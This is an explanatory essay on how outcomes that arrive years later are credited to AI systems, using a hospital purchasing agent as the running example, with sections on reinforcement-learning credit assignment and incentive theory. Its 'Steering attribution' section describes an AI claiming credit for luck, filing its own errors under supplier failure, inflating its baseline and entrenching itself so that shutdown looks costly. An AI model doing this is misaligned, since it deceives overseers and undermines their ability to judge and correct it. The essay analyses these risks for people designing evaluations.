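# Crediting Long-Delayed Outcomes to AI Systems, and How the Credit Can Be Steered

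## What it takes to credit an outcome to an AI system

Attribution is a judgement of how much of an outcome a given agent or action caused. Investors make such judgements about fund managers, courts make them about drivers, and an organisation that hands long-running work to an AI system has to make them about software. Attribution is fairly easy when the result arrives within minutes, as when a program runs or crashes. It is harder when the result arrives months or years after the system acted, because markets, other people and chance have also had time to affect the result.

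Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, has a version of this difficulty called the credit assignment problem. The problem is how to divide the reward or blame for an outcome among the earlier actions, or the agents, that led to it. Marvin Minsky described it in 1961. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that it matters more as learning systems move to tasks with longer delays and more randomness.

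Suppose a group of hospitals puts an AI system in charge of its purchasing for three years. The system picks suppliers, signs contracts and decides when to order everything from surgical gloves to scanners. After the third year, the group's finance committee adds up what the hospitals paid and judges the system on that total.

The total cost is the *outcome*. The *horizon* is the time between an action and the moment someone judges its results. It is three years for a contract the system signed in its first week and a month for an order it placed near the end. The finance committee is the *evaluator*, the person, institution or model that judges the agent's results and sets its reward. An *exogenous event* is something that affects the outcome but that the agent did not cause, such as a fall in the price of rubber or a bad influenza winter. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep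 Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls these events "external factors". They can hide the link between what an agent did and the reward it got.

### The outcome that nobody sees

Suppose the hospitals paid 300 million dollars in the three years before the system took over and 282 million in the three years under it. The committee sees a saving of 18 million, but glove and drug prices fell over those years, and the old purchasing staff would have paid 285 million. The system therefore saved the hospitals 3 million, and the other 15 million came from falling prices. If prices had risen instead, the system might have paid 310 million where the staff would have paid 330 million. The committee would then have seen an overrun of 10 million, even though the system had saved 20 million.

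What would have happened had the agent acted differently, or not been there, is the *counterfactual*. The agent's contribution is then a subtraction:

contribution = actual outcome − counterfactual outcome

The difference is 282 − 285 = −3, and because these are costs, a negative number is an improvement. Li and colleagues define the contribution of a set of actions in the same way, as the observed result minus the result after swapping those actions for others, with everything outside the agent's control kept as it was. So the committee should compare the system with the old staff facing the same prices and the same winter, rather than with the old staff in an average three years. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) distinguish "What would happen if", which calls for an average over possible futures, from "What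 would have happened if", which is about the one future that actually occurred.

We also have to specify what "not been there" means, since somebody else would have bought the gloves. Li and colleagues list several stand-ins for the agent's actual choices: random choices, the choices of some fixed reference policy, or whatever the same agent usually does. Almost any buyer scores well against random ordering. A comparison with the old staff's rules helps show whether the hospitals should have adopted the system. A comparison with the system's own usual conduct is useful more narrowly, for finding out whether one particular contract made a difference, and Li and colleagues use this kind of comparison to train their agents. All of these comparisons are legitimate, but they can give very different numbers for the same three years.

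The committee will never see the second term of the subtraction, whichever stand-in it picks. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, following work by Rubin (1974) and Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient called Joyce. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors will see her live another four years, but they will not learn that she would have died after one year with the new surgery. At least half of the information needed to calculate the effect on Joyce is missing, and more careful records of her actual treatment would not supply it. A researcher working in a simulator can rerun an episode with different actions, but the hospital group cannot rerun its three years.

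Evaluators therefore use a *baseline*, an estimate of the counterfactual against which they compare the actual outcome. The committee in the example used a crude one, the previous period's spending. Write Y for the actual cost, Y₀ for the counterfactual cost and B for the baseline. The saving that the committee credits to the system is Y − B, and

Y − B = (Y − Y₀) + (Y₀ − B)

Here Y − Y₀ is the contribution and Y₀ − B is the error in the baseline. With the numbers above, −18 = −3 + (−15). The credit includes all of this error, and nobody can work out its size from the hospitals' accounts. Anyone who can change B can therefore change the credit without buying gloves at a lower price.

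### Cause, reward and responsibility

Causing an outcome, deserving a reward for it, and being responsible for it are different things, though people often confuse them. A lottery shows the difference between the first two. In the opening example of *Skill or Luck?* (2024), A and B each pick their favourite numbers and only A wins the million-dollar prize. In one sense A's pick caused the win, since other numbers would have won nothing in the same draw. But every pick in a fair lottery has the same expected value, so rewarding A's choice would encourage nothing worth repeating. *Skill or Luck?* therefore counts the win as luck, and splits an agent's return into a part the agent caused and a part outside its control.

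Similarly, suppose the hospital system signs a three-year fixed-price contract for gloves, and a month later a factory fire doubles the market price. The contract caused a large saving, but the system deserves a reward only if signing was a good decision given what it could have known at the time. A committee that rewards the saving regardless will encourage the system to lock in prices even when that is unwise.

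Responsibility depends on duties and authority. Suppose instead that the glove supplier goes bankrupt and the wards run short. The system's choice of supplier may well have caused the shortage, but the purchasing director who waived the rule about keeping a reserve is responsible for it. Mesnard and colleagues address cause and reward but not responsibility, which is reasonable for a training method. Outside training, cause, reward and responsibility are hard to separate, because a finding about cause tends to determine who gets paid and who gets sued.

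### Why judge an AI system on long-run results

To avoid this trouble, the committee could approve or reject the system's purchasing plans as they come in and ignore the three-year total. But a plan can win approval by only looking good. One with confident forecasts and a neat table of suppliers may please the committee in January and still cost the hospitals more by the third December. Rewarding results (outcome supervision) and rewarding plans that the evaluator approves (process supervision) fail in different ways, but rewarding results is appealing because a high bill counts against the system however well the plan read.

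A well-known source of this worry is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whichever works, because the result is quick and easy to measure. Trial and error gives no usable signal to someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano draws the same distinction between lowering the number of reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising wealth on paper and raising real control over resources. Because machine learning can search over a huge number of strategies, he expects it to increase the advantage that easily measured goals already have.

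One of his examples is directly about attribution. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world. Over time, instead of having an impact, they end up among advisers "who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact." The advisers can do this without touching the investors' accounts, by changing what the investors believe their money achieved.

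The essay describes a scenario and contains no data. In the discussion below it, Tobias Baumann objected that people and organisations already chase what is easy to measure, and that advanced AI might make this better or worse. Christiano replied that much of machine learning is trying many things and doing more of what works, which suits measurable goals especially well. He agreed that AI doesn't have to work this way, but his reply seems fair for current training methods.

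Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, later raised an objection that bears more closely on delay. He argued that training a system by trial and error on tasks whose results take years is very hard, so developers will mostly train on tasks with quick feedback and count on the skills to carry over. He saw little reason for a system that understands the world in detail to then favour easily measured goals on the long tasks. He also distinguished measurements that are easy enough to collect for training from those that are harder to collect and that people use to check a system after deployment. In his view, a system that has never trained on the harder kind will not game it. For the hospitals, quick approval ratings would be the easy measurement, and the three-year total would remain a reliable check.

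Christiano accepted the distinction but expected the gap between the two kinds of measurement to be much smaller. He thought it quite realistic to collect ten thousand historical examples of one-year plans, and put the chance that long-run consequences would prove too expensive for training at close to even. He also argued that a longer horizon does not by itself produce better goals. A system may learn to do what its evaluators will rate highly in a year instead of what they want, and the evaluators will not be able to tell from the ratings which it has learned. Ngo answered that selection on results that take years is a very weak force because it is so slow, and that AI systems are shaped mostly by deliberate design and quick trials. They agreed that the crux was how systems generalise from their training to longer tasks, but neither claimed to have settled it.

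Ngo's point holds best for the first system the hospitals use, if nobody trained it on three-year totals. It weakens once a vendor uses those totals to train the next version or to choose which version to sell. From then on, both the total and whatever explanation of it the committee believes are targets as well as checks.

### Steering attribution

Steering attribution means acting to change how people explain an outcome, as distinct from improving the outcome. The purchasing system has three routes:

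- Claiming credit for luck: glove prices fall worldwide, and the system's annual report puts the saving down to its own negotiating.
- Shifting blame: the system orders too few ventilator filters, pays triple for an emergency delivery, and files the extra cost under "supplier failure".
- Shaping the counterfactual: the system builds the committee's estimate of "cost without AI" from suppliers' list prices, which hardly any hospital pays, so that ordinary contracts look like bargains.

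In each case the hospitals' bill stays the same and the ledger records it correctly. Falsifying the measurement is a different offence, such as entering 270 million when the hospitals paid 282 million. An auditor with the invoices can catch that, but would find nothing wrong with a correct total that has a misleading explanation. The system changes the outcome itself when it negotiates a lower price with a supplier, or when it buys thinner gloves that tear, which is bad purchasing but still lowers the bill.

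A harder case arises when the system changes the counterfactual itself as well as the committee's estimate of it. Suppose it signs contracts so intricate that only it can manage them, while the hospitals' own buyers leave for other jobs. By the third year, switching the system off really would be expensive. If the committee compares the current bill with the bill after a shutdown tomorrow, it will credit the system with a large contribution, part of which reflects damage the system itself caused. The committee can avoid this error by asking what the hospitals would have paid had they never adopted the system, though that is harder to estimate.

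A system can also benefit from misattribution without intending to, because training strengthens whatever preceded the credited reward. Mesnard and colleagues explain this with a girl called Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan, a strong player, scores the winning goal. Under a standard training method with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, everything Alice did in the game becomes more likely next time, including her mistakes. Such methods subtract the expected reward before they update, but Alice knew nothing about Megan beforehand. She would have thought a win and a loss equally likely, for an expected reward of 0, so the whole +1 counts as better than expected. If the estimate were revised afterwards to account for Megan's skill, it would be close to +1, and the win would barely change how Alice plays.

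This kind of error averages out over enough games. Mesnard and colleagues describe the crude method as unbiased but very noisy. A purchasing system with a three-year horizon has few outcomes to average, and the noise in each grows with the delay. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that depends on the agent's own behaviour. If some versions of the system happen to write reports that attribute price falls to skilful negotiation, and the committee believes them, those versions will collect extra credit period after period. Training will then strengthen the way they write reports along with the way they buy gloves, and more data would strengthen the reporting habit further.

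## How delay mixes an agent's contribution with outside events

Waiting longer for a result can make an agent's contribution harder or easier to see, depending on whether the contribution keeps growing during the wait and on how the outside events add up. Some arithmetic with invented figures for the hospital group shows the difference. It assumes for now that the finance committee's baseline is right on average, so the only error comes from outside events pushing results above or below that baseline.

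### One good decision and many noisy months

Suppose the purchasing system cancels an unneeded scanner order, which saves 5 million dollars in the first month, and from then on buys exactly as the old staff would have. The monthly bill also varies around its expected level for reasons such as influenza and late deliveries. These variations are independent from month to month and have a standard deviation (their typical size) of 2 million dollars.

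Independent jumps partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of the number of months. After T months it is 2√T million, while the saving is still 5 million. The ratio of effect to noise is therefore

5 / (2√T)

which is 2.5 after one month, 0.72 after twelve and 0.42 after thirty-six. If the jumps follow a bell curve, a committee that looks after one month has less than a 1% chance of seeing an overrun where there was really a saving. After a year the chance is 24%, and after three years it is 34%.

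The committee could average its result with those of other hospital groups that made the same decision, provided the noise in each group is independent. The standard error of an average over n groups is the noise in one group divided by √n. A common rule of thumb is that an effect should be at least two standard errors, which here requires n to be at least 0.64T. That means 1 group after one month, 8 after twelve and 24 after thirty-six.

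The harm comes more from adding up the months than from the passage of time. If the committee knew that the saving fell in the first month, it could check that month's bill three years later and the ratio would still be 2.5. A saving in month thirty would be just as easy to detect if the committee knew to look there. The committee uses the three-year total because it doesn't know when the effects occur, or because it worries that a saving in one month will lead to a cost in another.

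### Savings that keep coming

Now suppose the system saves a steady amount d every month, against independent monthly noise of size s. After T months the saving is dT and the noise is s√T, so the ratio is

d√T / s

The ratio of saving to noise grows with time. With a saving of 1 million a month and the same noise of 2 million, it is 0.5 after one month, 2 after sixteen months and 3 after thirty-six. The committee would learn very little about this system from a monthly review and quite a lot from a three-year review.

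This result depends on outside events that cancel. Suppose instead that drug prices settled at a new level just before the system took over, so that every monthly bill misses the baseline by the same unknown amount. In the running total this looks like a steady trend, and the system's own steady saving looks the same. Let t be the standard deviation of the unknown monthly amount. Over T months it contributes tT to the scatter, and the ratio becomes

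dT / √(t²T² + s²T) = d / √(t² + s²/T)

As T grows, the last term approaches zero and the ratio approaches d/t, which it never exceeds. If t is also 1 million, the ratio will never exceed 1, even if the committee waits thirty years.

| Ratio of effect to noise | 1 month | 12 months | 36 months | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single saving of 5 million | 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.42 | falls to 0 |
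| Saving of 1 million a month | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.0 | grows without limit |
| Saving of 1 million a month, with an unknown price shift | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.95 | never above 1 |

Adding more hospitals doesn't help with the price shift if they all buy in the same market, because the shift affects them all. Information about the market itself would help. For example, if the committee could subtract the bills of a similar group that kept its old staff, the shared shift would cancel. The two groups' independent noise would combine to √2 times the noise of one group, and the ratio after thirty-six months would be about 2.1.

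Price changes can also accumulate, so that a rise in March still affects the bill in December. Suppose each month's change typically moves all later bills up or down by 0.2 million. The scatter in the total bill after T months then grows roughly as T to the power 1.5, faster than the savings, so even a reliable contribution gets harder to detect over time. A steady saving of 1 million a month adds up to 2.4 times the scatter after twelve months but only 1.4 times after thirty-six, before counting any other noise.

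So delay makes the agent's contribution harder to measure when that contribution lies in a few decisions, or when outside changes last. It makes the contribution easier to measure when the agent adds something every month and outside events cancel out. A real purchasing system would sign a few large contracts and place thousands of small orders, so the same three-year total could be decent evidence about the orders but poor evidence about the contracts.

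This noise makes the committee's estimate imprecise but not biased. An estimate is biased if it would still be wrong on average over many repetitions. Here it is too high as often as it is too low, so a system that saved nothing will appear to have wasted money about as often as it appears to have saved it. Even the lasting price shift is unbiased, because it could have gone either way, though the hospitals experience only one outcome and a longer record will not correct the resulting error. The estimate becomes biased if someone keeps the agents with the best records, since those will tend to be the lucky ones, or if the agent influences the baseline.

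### Return, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has a precise vocabulary for working out which actions an agent should repeat.

The agent starts in some situation, takes an action, may receive a reward, and moves to a new situation. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and one complete run is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards up to the end of the episode. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one.

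Nobody knows the return until the episode ends, so learning methods work with averages. The *value* of a situation is the average return from there on if the agent follows its policy. The *action value* is the average return if the agent first takes one particular action and then follows its policy. Subtracting gives the *advantage*:

advantage = action value − value

Suppose the policy is the old staff's rule of never signing fixed-price contracts, under which the hospitals would pay 10.3 million on average for the coming year's gloves. A supplier offers to fix the bill at 10 million. The advantage of signing is then 0.3 million. It has this value on the day of the decision, before anyone knows what glove prices will do.

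*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats the advantage as one of several measures of an action's influence, which an agent has to estimate from limited experience. It also distinguishes credit from optimality with an example in which the first choice alone decides whether the agent wins. After a correct first choice, every later action is optimal because none can change the result, but for the same reason none contributes to it. An agent can therefore act optimally even if neither people nor its training method have identified which action mattered.

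According to the survey, causal influence is a reliable measure of credit that holds up when circumstances change, but it is hard to discover from experience. Action values are easier to learn because they only record which returns tend to follow which actions, but they are more likely to fail when the environment changes.

Delay causes two further problems for these methods. First, discounting gives early actions less credit regardless of what they caused. In an example from Li and colleagues, a student earns a good grade by studying hard, but turning over the returned test happens much closer to the reward. Second, learning can be slow. In the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, the agent adjusts its estimate for each situation using its estimate for the next one, so a reward that comes only at the end affects estimates one step further back with each episode. With one decision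 a month and three years per episode, the final bill would take 36 episodes, or 108 years, to affect the estimate for the first month's decision. Several standard refinements speed this up, but they still assume that the actions closest to the reward matter most.

### Dividing a return into skill and luck

*Skill or Luck?* accounts exactly for the gap between the advantages of an agent's actions and the return it ends up with. The paper treats chance as the moves of an imaginary second player called "nature". The agent picks an action, and nature then picks the next situation according to fixed probabilities. Nature's move has an advantage too:

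luck of a step = value of the situation that came next − average value of the situations that could have come next

The return of any episode then splits into

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [A(sₜ, aₜ) + γB(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

Here G is the return, and V(s₀) is the value of the starting situation, meaning the average return from it. A is the agent's advantage at each step (skill), and B is nature's advantage (luck). If nothing in the environment is random, every B is zero and the agent's advantages account for all the variation around the average.

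The paper gives no odds or ticket price for its million-dollar lottery, so suppose a ticket costs one dollar and wins once in two million draws. A ticket then brings in 50 cents on average, for an expected loss of 50 cents. Take a person who buys a ticket half the time, and ignore discounting. The value before deciding is −$0.25. Buying has an advantage of −$0.25, since −0.50 is 0.25 worse than −0.25. Every set of numbers has the same expected result, so choosing favourite numbers has an advantage of zero. Then comes the draw:

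- for the winner, −0.25 − 0.25 + 0 + 999,999.50 = 999,999 dollars
- for a loser, −0.25 − 0.25 + 0 − 0.50 = −1 dollar

The lottery winner and loser have the same skill term, which is slightly negative because buying a ticket was a poor decision. The difference between their outcomes comes entirely from the draw. The luck terms average to zero over all possible draws.

This "skill" differs from the contribution the hospital committee wanted to measure. Suppose the system signs the glove contract at 10 million, and a factory fire then raises the market price enough that the old staff would have paid 14 million. The contribution is a saving of 4 million. The skill term is only 0.3 million, the advantage signing had on that day, and the luck term is zero because the fire did not change what the hospitals paid. A group that kept to the old rule would show no skill and 3.7 million of bad luck. A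 report can therefore make the same contract look brilliant or ordinary by switching between contribution and skill.

The split between skill and luck is exact only if the probabilities of outside events are right. Luck has to average to zero for every situation and action, and checking this requires knowing how likely each next situation was. These probabilities are usually unknown, so *Skill or Luck?* trains a separate neural network to approximate them. It also shows that the split is unique only if every possible transition had some chance of appearing in the recorded episodes. In tests on five simplified Atari games, including the luck term clearly improved scores in games with chance events and made no real difference in games without them. This is good evidence that estimating luck helps an agent learn, at least with 10 million frames of play to estimate it from.

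### Working backwards from the result

Another approach starts from the result and asks whether it changes the odds that the agent had taken a given action. This is hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019. One version, in the form the survey gives, credits an action with

(1 − p / h) × return

where p is how often the agent takes the action in that situation, and h is how often it had taken it in those episodes that ended with the same return.

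Suppose the system signs fixed-price contracts in 20% of the months when a supplier offers one. In the years that ended with a saving of 5 million, it signed in 50% of the months with an offer. The credit for signing is then (1 − 0.2/0.5) × 5 million, or 3 million. If it had signed in only 20% of those months, the credit would be zero, because signing would have been no more common in those years than overall. If there are enough years on record to estimate both frequencies, this calculation removes credit from actions that merely happened to precede a success.

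Li and colleagues argue that the approach still does not separate skill from luck, because it evaluates one action at a time and leaves out the combined effect of later actions. Their method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. It treats the agent's actions as the players and adds them one by one in random order. Each action's share is the change in the result when that action is added, averaged over all the orders. The method measures these changes by replaying the episode in a simulator with some actions swapped. With a hundred actions there are far too many combinations to try, so it samples them.

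The main gain comes from keeping chance events the same in the actual and alternative outcomes. In one illustration, a coin flip adds 100 or nothing to the return, and the agent's action adds 1 or nothing. The return has a standard deviation of about 50, so it takes a great many separate rounds to detect the action's effect, but comparing both actions under the same flip shows a difference of exactly 1 on the first try. The more closely the two outcomes are correlated, the more of the noise cancels.

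### The SkillLuck experiment

To check whether a method assigns credit correctly, researchers need an environment where they know the right answer. Li and colleagues built one called SkillLuck. Each episode has 100 steps, with two possible actions at each step. The first action picks a branch. On the skill branch, only the last action affects the reward, with one choice earning 1 and the other earning 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip near the start determines whether the agent gets a similar reward or nothing, and its later actions have no effect. A competent agent should choose the skill branch, where it can earn 1 every time instead of a similar reward half the time.

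An untrained agent has no reason to prefer the skill branch. If it picks its last action at random, it earns 0.5 on average on either branch, so either first action has an advantage of zero. The advantage correctly gives no credit to the last action on the luck branch, but it doesn't reflect the higher reward available on the skill branch until the agent has learned how to finish that branch.

The paper predicts that its method will give the last action on the luck branch no credit, and will give the first action more credit for choosing skill than for choosing luck. It predicts that hindsight credit assignment will fail because the two branches end in situations that look the same, so the method cannot tell from the ending how the agent got there. It also expects that at 100 steps, methods that cannot carry credit back over the delay will settle for the luck branch.

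The researchers compared their method with eight earlier credit assignment methods and two widely used general ones, REINFORCE and PPO. They ran each condition 50 times, for up to 3,000 episodes per run. A run succeeded if the agent chose the best action more than 90% of the time at every point where the choice mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

Without added noise, several of the older methods did as well as the new one or better, and hindsight credit assignment failed as predicted. The researchers then added noise to the rewards with a standard deviation of 3, three times the most the agent can earn on the skill branch. All the older methods got worse, REINFORCE and PPO failed, and the new method performed best. Several methods could therefore handle a delay of this length when there was no added noise, but the standard ones could not handle delay and noise together.

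A second test resembles the single saving of 5 million. Only the first of 100 actions matters, and the right choice raises the final reward by 1, while every step adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. Leaving discounting aside, the total noise has a standard deviation of 10 × √100 = 100, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.01. Over 1,000 runs, the new method always succeeded, while REINFORCE succeeded in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. With two actions to choose from, 58% is not much better than chance, and the paper describes REINFORCE as drifting at random.

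Delay can also hurt learning when there is no noise. In a chain of up to 25 steps, the agent had to pass up a small immediate reward at every step to reach a larger one at the end. Every method had one successful episode to learn from. The performance of all the other methods had collapsed by 15 steps. The new method worked on longer chains, but only when combined with a scheme for revisiting important episodes, and it too got worse on the longest chains.

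The test environments are tiny, and the people who designed the method also designed most of the tests, but the results still isolate the mechanism well. The new method's advantage under noise comes from repeated comparison with a replay, which requires a simulator that can be reset. The replay reuses the recorded chance events only while it follows the recorded path. Once an alternative action leads to a new situation, the simulator draws fresh events and some of the noise returns. In the hospital example, a replay with a different supplier might also have a different winter.

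### Language-model agents and longer tasks

The same problem appears when developers train language models on tasks with many steps. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, describe how a training method that simply passes the final reward back to every step reinforces useless actions in successful attempts and suppresses useful actions in failed ones.

Their remedy uses the text the environment returns after each action. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a reply such as "Nothing happens" lowers the weight of the step, and one such as "You open ..." raises it. A run of fruitless steps lowers the weight further. With the smaller of two models, this raised the success rate in ALFWorld to 95%, against 93% for the best rival method. On a simulated shopping site, the rival had the higher success rate, 79% against 76%. The remedy works best where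 the feedback promptly shows whether a step achieved something. A supplier's confirmation email, for example, shows that the hospitals have signed a contract, but not whether signing was wise.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) finds across 1,547 papers on multi-step agents that a single reward or pass mark at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by producing signals for individual steps. One person classified the papers, largely by automatic rules, so this is a broad impression of the field rather than a measurement.

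"Long" in this literature usually refers to the number of steps. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon that way, and Huo and colleagues allow at most 50 steps in the household tasks and 30 on the shopping site. If a purchasing system signs one contract and the result arrives after three years of outside events, the task still has a horizon of one step. Success at 50 quick steps in a simulator is therefore weak evidence that a method can assign credit for slow outcomes.

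### A deployment that happens once

All of these methods learn from many episodes. SkillLuck allowed 3,000 per run, which would take the hospitals 9,000 years at three years each. A vendor could gather episodes faster by installing the system at 200 hospital groups at once, which would help with local noise such as a burst pipe in one warehouse. It would do little about a worldwide fall in glove prices, because that affects all 200 groups in the same three years and so gives the vendor only one episode to learn from.

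The methods also need a good model of the environment, either to replay an episode or to estimate how likely each outside event was. This is realistic for parts of purchasing, such as simulating how fast a hospital group's wards use up gloves. It is much harder to model how a supplier would have answered a different offer, or how likely a factory fire was. Li and colleagues list correlated outside noise among the things their method leaves out, and lasting price changes are noise of this kind. They cause no special difficulty if the model includes the price level as part of the situation, but if it doesn't, the error persists from month to month, as in the calculation where the ratio never rose above 1.

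Finally, in these experiments the agent has no influence on the model used to judge it. SkillLuck's rules stay the same whatever the agent does, and *Skill or Luck?* trains its model of chance as a separate network. The hospitals' purchasing system, however, keeps the records of quotes, refusals and delivery times that anyone would need to build such a model. It may also be the only party that received the offers it turned down.

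The system's records could greatly change how the committee divides a saving between skill and luck. Suppose a fall in prices saves the hospitals 15 million, and that it had a one in three chance of happening whoever did the buying. The expected saving at the start was 5 million, so the correct split is 5 million expected, nothing for skill and 10 million for luck. Now suppose the system's records lead the committee to a different model, in which prices had an 80% chance of falling if the buyer opened talks with suppliers, as the system did, and a 20% chance otherwise. Measured against the old staff, who would not have opened talks, the split becomes 3 million expected, 9 million for skill and 3 million for luck. Both splits add up to 15 million, so the committee cannot tell from the accounts which model is right.

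## How an unskilled agent can build a good record

The finance committee can't remove the noise from a three-year total, but it can choose what other evidence to consider before it sets the reward. Economists study this choice as part of moral hazard, the problem of paying someone whose actions the payer cannot see. They have described what a well-designed reward would depend on and how an agent with no skill can collect one.

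### Which information should affect the reward

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a principal who hires an agent and sees the outcome x but not the agent's effort a. Chance affects x too. The agent dislikes both effort and risk, so pay that depends heavily on x encourages effort but also makes the agent carry the risk of events he did not cause. Now suppose the two of them can also observe some signal y. Holmstrom proved that a contract using y can make both of them better off unless the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

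f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Effort appears only in the factor that does not contain y, so once the principal knows x, y adds no information about effort. Basing pay on y as well would be like basing part of it on a coin toss. Under the informativeness principle, pay should depend on a signal only if the signal adds to what the outcome already shows about the agent's actions. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends the analysis to cases that a technical assumption in Holmstrom's proof excluded.

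The hospitals' purchasing system has no influence on an index of world glove prices, but the index passes this test because a bill of 282 million dollars is better evidence of careful buying when prices are high than when they are low. In another of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman looks after some parts of a machine but has no control over another. If the machine runs for a given time before failing, he should be paid more when the other part caused the failure. His own parts lasted at least that long, which is evidence of good work.

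The result shows that even casual supervision has some value if it costs nothing, but not how much a signal is worth. Holmstrom adds that a principal can save money by collecting the signal only after a bad outcome. Companies don't always follow the principle, and some pay their executives for luck. Holmstrom's model gives the agent a single choice, how hard to work, so the agent cannot look for easier ways to produce the same signal.

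### Effort spent on looking able

Signal jamming means distorting the information another party receives. *Promotion Signaling and Signal Jamming* (2026) names two classic papers on it, one by Fudenberg and Tirole on predatory behaviour by firms and one by Holmstrom on career concerns.

In the career-concerns model, nobody knows a worker's ability, including the worker. Output is ability plus effort plus noise, and next year's pay depends on how able employers think the worker is. Employers expect some effort, so they subtract it from the output before they estimate ability. In equilibrium they subtract the right amount, so the worker's effort doesn't mislead them. But a worker who slacked off would face the same subtraction and look less able than he is, so he keeps working. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in the model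 and found its results qualitatively unchanged.

The worker's effort is at least productive, whereas the managers modelled in Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) give up good investments to raise current earnings. Investors expect this and adjust for it, but the managers take that expectation as given and continue. For the hospitals, suppose the purchasing system can run down the glove store every December, which cuts the year's bill by 2 million but costs 2.5 million to reverse in January. The committee knows this and adds 2 million back to the bill every December. A system that left the store alone would then appear to have overspent by 2 million, so the system keeps running it down, and the hospitals lose half a million a year even though the committee isn't deceived. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) reports that there is still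 little large-scale, well-identified evidence that such behaviour greatly reduces real firms' long-term value.

One might expect noisier results to encourage more signal jamming, but in this model they discourage it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) solves a two-period version and finds that equilibrium effort falls as the noise grows and rises with uncertainty about ability. With bell-curve distributions, the weight that employers put on a surprising result is

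weight = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

Suppose the true three-year savings of different purchasing systems have a standard deviation of 3 million. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 million, each extra million of apparent saving raises the committee's estimate by 9/25, or 0.36 million. Independent monthly jumps of 2 million would add up to noise of 12 million over three years. Each extra million would then raise the estimate by only 0.06 million, so it would hardly be worth spending much to look a million better.

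This protection works only if the committee knows how noisy the results are. An agent can defeat it by producing results that look precise but carry hidden risk.

### Copying a skilled manager's record

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) showed how far an agent can go in building a good record without skill. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds that usually charge 1% to 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. Many show investors only their audited gains and losses.

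*Hedge Fund Wizards* (Foster and Young, 2007), a newspaper article, describes a man called Oz who has no investment talent but raises 100 million dollars. He finds an event with a one in ten chance of happening within the year, such as a severe hurricane in Florida. He sells 110 million options for 10 cents each, which brings in 11 million dollars. Each option pays a dollar if the event happens. Oz puts 110 million into safe government bills to cover the options and keeps a million for computers and staff. Nine times out of ten the event does not happen, the fund reports a gross return of 15.4 million, and Oz makes over 3 million. If the event does happen, the option holders take the 110 million. He has a nearly 60% chance of getting through five years this way.

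The theorem generalises this trick. Let x be the factor by which a fund's return beats the benchmark in a year, so that x = 1.10 means 10% more. A manager is unskilled if none of his strategies gives an average x above 1. To reach a chosen x, he starts with w dollars and sells q options that each pay one dollar if a rare event happens. If v is the price of an option, he can cover all of them when

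q = w + vq, or q = w / (1 − v)

He picks an event for which v = 1 − 1/x, which makes q equal to xw. If the event doesn't happen, the fund is x times as large as it would have been, and if it does, the fund is wiped out. At a fair price the chance of the event is v, and in Foster and Young's model of the market it is never more than v. The fund therefore survives the year with probability at least 1/x. Over T years,

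probability of the record x₁, ..., x_T ≥ 1 / (x₁ × x₂ × ... × x_T)

The unskilled manager can copy any run of returns that never falls below the benchmark, including an irregular one, without knowing how the skilled manager earns them. He can make the whole bet on a single day each year and leave the money in the benchmark investment the rest of the year. The method also works when the benchmark is risky, such as a portfolio of shares.

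The theorem also shows that, under any contract that never makes the manager pay, the unskilled manager's expected fee is at least as high a share of his average return as the fee of the skilled manager he copies. He earns less in dollars because his fund grows more slowly on average. Foster and Young add that it makes little difference to investors whether he is deceiving them or himself. Someone who sincerely believes he has found a bargain in hurricane options will produce the same record.

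### How much a clean record proves

To show a 10% excess return every year, the manager bets each year that an event with a one-in-eleven chance won't happen. His chance of keeping a clean record is 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%, over ten years and about 15% over twenty.

Suppose one manager in ten is skilled and beats the benchmark by 10% every year, while the other nine use the trick with independent bets. Of 1,000 managers, the 100 skilled ones will all have clean records after ten years, but so will about 347 of the 900 mimics. The chance that a manager with a clean record is skilled is 100/447, or about 22%. The record would have to stay clean for 54 years before that chance reached 95%.

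Smaller claims are easier to fake. The table shows the same calculation for a skilled manager who beats the benchmark by only 2% a year.

| Years of clean record | Mimics still clean, 10% a year | Chance of skill | Mimics still clean, 2% a year | Chance of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 15% | 91% | 11% |
| 10 | 39% | 22% | 82% | 12% |
| 20 | 15% | 43% | 67% | 14% |

A longer record helped with the purchasing system that saved a steady amount every month, because the total saving grew faster than the visible noise. But the mimic's record has no visible noise, so a test based on the scatter in past returns would give overwhelming evidence of skill, even though all the risk lies in an event that hasn't happened yet.

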